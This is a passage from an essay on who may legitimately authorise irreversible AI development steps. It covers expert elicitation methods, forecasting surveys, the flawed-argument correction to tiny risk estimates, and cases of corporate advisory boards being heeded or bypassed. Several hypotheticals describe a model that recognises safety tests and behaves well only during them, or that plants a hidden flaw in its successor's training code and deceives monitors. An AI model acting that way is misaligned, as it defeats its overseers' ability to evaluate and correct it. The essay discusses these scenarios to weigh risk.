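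The main disagreement is about whether institutions can move fast enough. Governments now discuss the subject at the highest level, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2022. In September 2026, Altman argued at the United Nations Security Council for international oversight (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). But discussion alone doesn't stop a training run, and the White House accord that followed was voluntary.

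Yudkowsky's recommendations now depend on governments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, go further in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for a globally coordinated halt and write that something has gone wrong if AI companies get a vote on what happens next. They want policymakers to consult people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign compliance. If they are right, the decision belongs to someone other than the dozen people, who therefore shouldn't be choosing advisers for it.

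### The long reflection

Some choices might not need anyone's permission yet because they can wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time working out what kind of future it wants, a period he calls the long reflection. William MacAskill, another philosopher, supports the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he thinks the world will probably manage only an approximation of it. Even several centuries of debate would be short compared with a future that could last for millions of years.

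The proposal partly solves the problem of future generations, since people born during the long reflection could take part in it. The present generation would also have less to authorise, because a temporary ban on dangerous AI needs a weaker mandate than a permanent plan for civilisation.

But during the long reflection, somebody would have to stop everyone else from making permanent choices. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would require something like a world government. Such a government might not give up its power when the debate ended, and then the long reflection would itself have been an irreversible decision. A team considering a pivotal act therefore can't justify it just by promising that everyone will have a say afterwards. The team would also have to show what would make it, or whoever held power next, keep that promise.

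### The dispute over handing authority to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to these systems. Supporters argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters.

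Mills quoted an earlier interview in which Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety depend on the decision. She also reported his view that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Two of Anthropic's rivals objected to the whole idea, though neither named the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

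Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security should never come at the cost of "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Castro, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

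Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He had a point, since all of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. But The Straits Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that his post didn't address his own earlier remarks.

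His distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a car, because a passenger can get out and a city can ban the car. It works less well for AI research. Anthropic said, according to The Straits Times, that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeding up the development of the next model. Writing each piece of code is only a task, but together the pieces help determine what the next model will be like. Amodei accepts that this area may need limits.

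Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz's own complaint is about the whole industry. He thinks most of the companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan for superintelligence. The only workable alternative he knows of is not to build it.

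In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if "we" had first determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. She asks where "the consent of most of humanity" would come into such a plan. If "we" means a dozen people, their satisfaction does not replace everyone else's agreement, however thorough their tests.

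There may never be a single moment when anyone asks the people at risk for their consent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues against the belief that AI will gradually take over the running of companies and governments, which he calls the silent consensus. He published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a Harvard lecture, as his own view. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, quotes him as saying that people share this belief because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. He conceded that he could be wrong if companies run by AI start to beat those run by people.

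If competition shifts authority to AI one task at a time, the public will have nothing to vote on until it is too late to refuse. Any requirement for permission would therefore have to apply to identifiable steps, such as the first time a company lets a model approve its successor's training run.

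## Asking experts for probabilities

Anyone who accepts or refuses a risk on the public's behalf needs to know how large it is. No accident statistics exist for models that help to build their successors, so the dozen people have to rely on judgement. They could use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or other estimates from experts and combining them. If they just asked a few specialists in a meeting, the most senior or most confident person would probably sway the rest.

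### How an elicitation runs

The organisers first word the question precisely. If the dozen people ask how dangerous it is to use their new model for research, one expert may think of stolen weights and another of human extinction. A better question would be: "If the company lets this model write its successor's training code for six months under current monitoring, what is the chance that the model inserts a harmful flaw that nobody finds before the successor is in use?" In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend specifying the time, the place, the units and any other condition that could change the answer.

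A single phrase in a forecasting question can determine which events count. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated when American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

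Each expert then answers alone. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. For the probability of a single event, they leave out the confidence rating. Starting with the extremes makes people look for evidence that would support them, and stops them from fixing on their first guess. Hemming and colleagues also suggest holding back background data until after this round, because experts tend to stay too close to any number they have been shown.

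Next, a facilitator shows the group all the answers and reasons, usually without names. The experts compare how they understood the question and challenge each other's evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, which helps keep their errors independent. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

According to Hemming and colleagues, preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks for up to 20 or 30 questions. A team that has to decide this month would need to have a panel and draft questions before it finished training the model.

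### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The oldest common method is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed during the Cold War. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes its three basic features: the experts don't know who gave which opinion, they answer in several rounds after seeing a summary of the previous one, and the group's final answer is a statistic such as the median. Opinions usually converge from round to round, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate, since people may just drift toward the middle.

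The evidence on Delphi's accuracy is fairly good. A review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate opinions in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

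The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi with open discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested it on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish divers would count on a particular reef. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individual participants. Each group had only five to nine members, and pooling the estimates of all 58 people brought no further gain. This suggests that a small panel can be enough, which matters to a team with a secret to protect.

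The reef study also found that experience, job titles and people's ratings of their own expertise didn't predict who would be accurate. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so the improvement may have come partly from thinking about the questions twice.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and young researchers, to judge whether 25 social science findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Their average judgement was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. After discussion, 254 individual estimates improved and 121 got worse. Wintle and colleagues also describe a study of cancer research in which 73% of experts' forecasts favoured a successful repeat, but all five repeats failed. Structuring the group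 doesn't help much if a whole field is too optimistic about its own work.

Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Besides the real questions, they answer others from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. An expert's 90% ranges should contain the true answer about 90% of the time, and the closer they come to that, the higher the expert's calibration score. Experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the two scores combine to set each expert's weight, and warn that the method is demanding to carry out.

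The testing seems worthwhile because many experts do badly. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later compared weighted with unweighted panels in 49 studies, using some test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panels. The weighted panels did better in 42 studies. Cooke co-wrote both evaluations of his own method, though the data are public.

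Researchers have started to use these methods to estimate risks from AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest test task that a hypothetical model could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to build and deploy working malware. Repeating this with harder tasks turns a test score into a probability. This takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each of nine experts had to supply 50 sets of estimates for one kind of ransomware attack.

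Language models could answer much faster than an expert panel, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether they can replace one. It cites an earlier experiment in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. A team that asked models about the risks of models would also be relying on sources that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Combining the answers

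Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 20) ÷ 3, or 7.0%, and the median is 1%. The team could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of about 1 to 73, or a probability of 1.3%.

If the dozen people had agreed to go ahead only when the risk was below 5%, then with the same expert estimates they would stop if they used the arithmetic mean and proceed if they used either of the other two rules. With a limit of 1.2%, they would proceed only if they used the median.

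The rules differ in how they treat an extreme answer, as the table shows.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer becomes 60% | Lowest answer becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 20.4% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.14% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the three experts is right and nobody can tell which. It barely changes whether one expert answers one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean reflects that difference, but one overconfident optimist can then cut the result tenfold, and an answer of zero would make the result zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to summarise the first round for that reason.

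For an irreversible decision, I would be wary of any rule that discards the 20%. The expert who gave it may be confused, or may be the only one of the three to have noticed a way for the model to deceive the monitors. The discussion round is meant to find out which. If the gap remains, the decision-maker should see all three answers as well as the combined one. The team should also choose the rule for combining answers before it sees any, so that it can't pick the one that gives the result it wants.

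Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can mislead. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range for some quantity runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11. The averages give a range from 5 to 6, which both experts think is probably wrong. It is better to combine each expert's full spread of beliefs and then take the middle of the result. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined beliefs was close to the true figure of 200. Across the 49 studies, averaging middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining full beliefs with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with weights based on test scores.

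### What forecasters expect from AI

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could lead people to agree about the largest risks. The study ran for four months and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions about world events. They made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

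According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These estimates had barely changed after months of structured debate with money at stake. A team shouldn't expect a panel that meets for a week to do better on the same question.

Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four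 measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

The other results don't show that the specialists are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People who did well on the short-range questions were as worried about the long-range risks as people who did badly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Cooke's weights here. The dozen people could easily write test questions from their own unpublished results, and the scores might show whom to trust about the model's behaviour next month, but not necessarily about a catastrophe.

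The median of the whole panel was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, so a panel is still a better source than a favourite adviser.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys repeatedly. In the 2026 survey, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under a slow scenario and a rapid one. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

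| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2022, which were about extinction. But they show how much the answer depends on the speed of progress, and a frontier developer may know more about that than a panel that hasn't seen its model.

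Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities of harm than experts do. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a smaller disaster before the end of 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The groups seem to agree fairly well that AI will do serious harm, but they have disagreed much more about whether it could end humanity, which is the question that matters most for an irreversible decision.

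### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Sometimes experts can calculate a risk instead of guessing at it. In 1942, perhaps eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

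Hans Bethe, later head of the project's theoretical division, worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos. The main reason was that the hot gas would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. In 1946, after the first test, the physicists wrote up a version in which they assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain. They still found that the reaction would die out, and they ended by recommending further work.

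The physicists were right, but how they handled the question is not very reassuring. Everyone who checked the calculation worked for the project. Bethe said that Compton, one of its senior leaders, never saw his figures. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million, which amounts to nearly 800 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

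### When the reassuring argument is wrong

Nine years after the first nuclear test, designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this case to show that serious people in a mature science can make a large mistake even when they know the stakes are high.

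Their paper starts from a simple observation. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The real risk is a thousand times larger than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is also optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed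 papers are never retracted.

The main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety study put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was meant to estimate.

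The study gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If a collision had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to notice. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this error. Their new estimate of the risk was lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake did no harm. But the experts who wrote and approved the study had missed it.

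CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared more thoroughly before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Physicists wrote a safety report, and a committee of outside scientists reviewed it. The main fear was that the machine would create tiny black holes, and the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered each way that could happen. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would have become stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

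This is much safer than a single long chain of reasoning, because the later arguments still apply if the first one fails. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the report shouldn't settle the question, and they wanted experts from outside physics to examine it. Suppose the collider was acceptable only if it caused fewer than 1,000 expected deaths, and its safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a precise claim. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A theory can predict a probability that small, but nobody can be that sure the theory is correct.

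The same arithmetic applies to a developer's argument that its model is safe. Suppose the developer calculates a one in a million chance that the model will cause a catastrophe, but reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model recognised the tests and behaved well only for them. If a model that did this would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. A second safety argument with a 10% chance of being flawed would reduce this to about one in 20,000, but only if its flaws were independent of those in the first.

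Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. They admit that their own argument might be flawed, but even if there were a 90% chance of that, the one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

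The correction matters most when somebody claims that a risk is tiny. If experts already think the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a possible flaw in their reasoning could move the figure either way, and the size of the risk is a more obvious problem than the flaw.

### Likelihood and acceptable risk

When doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to act on rough probabilities, even if a sceptic would call them all guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. A careful procedure at least records where the probabilities came from and who disagreed.

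Experts' probabilities can't show how much risk is worth taking. Hemming and colleagues restrict elicitation to scientific questions and exclude value judgements. If the team asks its panel "Is it safe to continue?", each answer will mix facts and values, and the team will treat the experts' own tolerance for risk as knowledge.

Setting the limit first can also make the experts' disagreement matter less. With a limit of one in 10,000, answers of 0.1%, 1% and 20% all lead to the same decision, since even the most optimistic expert thinks the risk is ten times too high. The choice of formula matters only if the limit lies between 1% and 7%. Somebody other than the experts has to set the limit, preferably before anyone on the team knows the experts' answers.

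## Stakeholder panels and advisory boards

To help set that limit, the dozen people might consult a stakeholder panel, a group whose members speak for affected interests or fields of knowledge. It might include a nurse or a union official because the decision will affect hospitals or jobs. By contrast, the organisers of an expert panel look for people who are likely to get a fact right, and those of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot. A stakeholder panel also stays in place for years, so its members can learn how the company works.

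Companies' own advisory boards mostly consist of professors, lawyers and former officials, whom the company picks partly for their knowledge and partly for the groups they understand. When Google announced an outside council in 2019, Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that its members gave their own views and did not speak for their institutions. Such people can warn a team about harms it has overlooked, but they can't consent on anyone's behalf because nobody chose them as representatives.

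### Choices in setting up a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the options for a company that wants its board to reduce risk. The first appointments matter most, because boards usually choose their own later members. Meta used a special committee to help form its Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues generally favour such a committee. They also want the board to fill its own vacancies, since a company that kept choosing the members could gradually change the board's direction.

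A company shouldn't be able to dismiss members for their opinions. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Cutting a board's funding can have the same effect as dismissal, so Meta pays its board's budget, about $20 million a year, into a trust several years ahead.

Whether a board's advice is binding depends largely on the board's legal form. A company can sign a contract with a separate body and promise to obey its decisions, but the worst legal penalty for breaking that promise is a claim for breach of contract. A team that expected its model to put it permanently ahead might break the promise and pay the damages. When Schuett and colleagues were writing, Meta's board was the only one with binding powers, and those covered decisions about content. Meta can restore a deleted post in seconds,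 so it had given up very little control over irreversible decisions.

A board without binding powers depends on others listening to its advice. In *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) recommend that a board be able to publish its advice and say whether the company followed it. They would also give the board a veto, but they want a senior executive to chair it. An executive chair would get the board a hearing but would also answer to the people whose plans the board is judging. A simpler rule would require the team, before it acts, to write down its reasons for rejecting advice, so that directors or investigators could check them later.

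A board that needs a very large majority to adopt a decision may never adopt one. Deadlock stops the project if the company needs the board's approval, but the company can continue if the board is only advisory.

### Axon asked about one drone and announced another

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with some influence. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon had rejected other advice, and the members knew they were "advisory only".

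In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of a Taser-armed drone, which police would have used only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, the members took seriously the possibility that the drone could save lives, but most thought the pilot irresponsible while some police forces failed to enforce their own rules. They thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a pilot would need.

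On 2 June, just over a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to develop armed drones and station them in schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video. The board had never evaluated that use. On 6 June nine of its twelve members resigned. (Schuett and colleagues give nine of eleven, but the members' own figure fits the 8–4 vote.) Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one member who hadn't opposed it also resigned. Those who resigned complained about the new plan and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

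MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon halted the project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Futurism quoted its chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying the company was "pausing work on this project" to consult further. The resignations probably contributed to the halt, though the plan had also alarmed many people outside the board. The effect may not have lasted. Axon went on promoting armed drones at its own conference, and The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that it then bought a maker of military drones. By then, most of the people who had objected were no longer on the board. A mass resignation can work only once, and it removes the critics from the next discussion.

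The dozen people could bypass a panel in the same way without intending to. They might ask whether their model may write research code under supervision, get a cautious yes, and six months later let it approve training runs. Any advice should therefore name the use it covers, and the team should take any new use back to the panel.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, with eight members, four planned meetings and a promise to publish a summary of the discussions. Google ended the council on 4 April. Thousands of employees had signed an open letter calling for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that the employees objected to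 her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned.

Candelon and colleagues point out that Google also expected council members to work unpaid and hadn't made clear which projects they would examine or which executives would act on their advice. Because the council had no visible power over any decision, people had little to judge it by except its members.

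Picking only members to whom nobody objects would leave out a large part of any divided country, and those people will also have to live with the technology. Google's employees could fairly reply that a person hostile to a minority is a poor judge of how a product will affect it. Google had no procedure for settling this dispute that either side had reason to trust. If outside organisations had nominated the members under published rules, the argument would at least have taken place before the launch, and Google wouldn't have been the only party answering for the result.

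### A balloon that needed somebody else's permission

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study geoengineering that would reflect sunlight back into space. Its researchers planned to test a balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021. They would have released nothing into the air, so the physical risk was tiny. Critics were more worried about where the research would lead.

Harvard had set up an advisory committee for the project, but the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC), a state-owned company, was in charge of the balloon flight. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), SSC called a favourable recommendation from the committee "a basic prerequisite" for the flight but kept the final decision for itself.

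Fountain and Flavelle (2021) reported that the committee recommended suspending any test flights until it could make a final recommendation based on what it called "robust and inclusive public engagement in Sweden". It wanted to hear from Swedes in general and from the Sami, the region's Indigenous people. SSC cancelled the flight. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) quotes the committee as expecting a delay until 2022, but Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the balloon.

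The committee had no more legal power over the researchers than Axon's board had over Axon. Its advice carried weight because the researchers needed a launch site, and the site's operator, SSC, refused to go ahead without that advice. SSC was also talking to Swedish authorities and other experts, so it might have cancelled anyway. The case also shows the downside of a panel's caution, since a request for consultation before a harmless equipment test contributed to a delay that became permanent. Whether that was a loss depends on one's view of geoengineering research.

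### Did OpenAI's council change a release?

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (14 October 2025), OpenAI introduced a council of psychologists, doctors and other researchers it had chosen to advise it on how its products affect mental health. The company stated that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI says individual members had already helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents about a distressed teenager. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

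Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a January 2026 briefing at which the council unanimously opposed the plan. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age check. The check had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

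In March the company postponed the feature and then shelved it indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date. The outcome matched the advice, but there is little evidence that the advice caused it. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions pressure from staff and investors but not the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also mentions the advisers, along with lawsuits, trouble filtering out illegal content, and investors who saw "relatively small upside".

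OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on emotional attachment before deciding, which was close to the council's concern. The members may have helped employees who already had doubts make their case. On the public record, the council clearly influenced how some features worked, but nobody has shown that it stopped one.

### When the team picks its own advisers

A team can get a favorable answer from a panel without filling it with allies. Suppose that 60% of the qualified people in a large field would oppose a step. A majority of a randomly chosen panel of nine would then oppose it 73% of the time. If the team left out half of the likely opponents, perhaps because they seemed difficult to work with, that figure would fall to 33%. Each member could still be honest and well qualified, and an outsider reading their biographies would notice nothing wrong.

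After an internal OpenAI model solved more than 100 long-standing problems, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board on how to release such results. In September 2026 they declined and set up their own group, AGMAI, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told The Harvard Crimson for *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, who are unpaid, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company.

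Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality terms. He concedes that nine people can't represent all mathematicians. To make up for this, the group asked the whole field for its views and received more than 600 replies.

AGMAI published its first recommendations eight days after it launched. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they continue, it asks them to publish readable proofs, the prompts and estimated costs, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve.

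A week later OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), accused it of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central request. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published later that month, OpenAI announced three more discoveries and said it was changing its release process in response to academic feedback. It had asked outside experts to organise groups to study the new results, and to advise on how to publish them. Independent selection left the mathematicians free to ask for something OpenAI didn't want to do, but they had no way to make the company do it.

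A small team could let outside bodies, including its critics, choose most of the panel. The team could still object to candidates with a financial stake in a rival, but someone outside the team should judge those objections.

### Respectability and the price of ignoring advice

The main objection to panels is that they make a company look responsible without restraining it. A web page listing eight distinguished members may persuade a legislator that the company is being overseen. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams in the company might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board that can make only superficial checks. Jerome Buzzi, a reader of Hairer's post, doubted that OpenAI wanted advice, since it could easily have hired mathematicians to teach it academic standards.

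Hairer had expected companies to ignore the group or use it for publicity, but he joined because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about bad behaviour afterwards. That is a good reason for an adviser to take part, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to feel safer.

A better defence of panels is that ignoring them can be expensive. Members can publish a dissent or resign, and customers, employees, investors or regulators may react. Let *C* be the cost of that reaction to the company, *q* the chance that the protest reaches those people in time to matter, and *G* what the team expects to gain by going ahead. A team that cared only about its own interests would hold back when *q* × *C* is greater than *G*. If a scandal would cost $10 billion and has a 20% chance of breaking in time, the expected cost is $2 billion. That would deter the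 team from launching a product worth $1 billion, but not from pursuing a lead over rivals worth $100 billion.

The cases fit this pattern fairly well. Investors saw little profit in erotic chat, so OpenAI lost little by giving it up. Axon had publicly announced its drones before building them, and it sells to police forces that answer to elected officials. A model that speeds up building its successor is different, because *G* might be most of the company's future value. *C* could also shrink as the plan succeeds, because researchers' threat to quit weakens as AI takes over their work.

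Secrecy reduces *q*. If the dozen people switch their model to research this month and tell only the panel, a member who resigns may be free to say only that they have left. A journalist or regulator who knows what the panel was for can still learn something from an unexplained resignation. The signal would be much clearer if the team and the panel agreed in advance that members may say "we advised against a major step" without describing the step.

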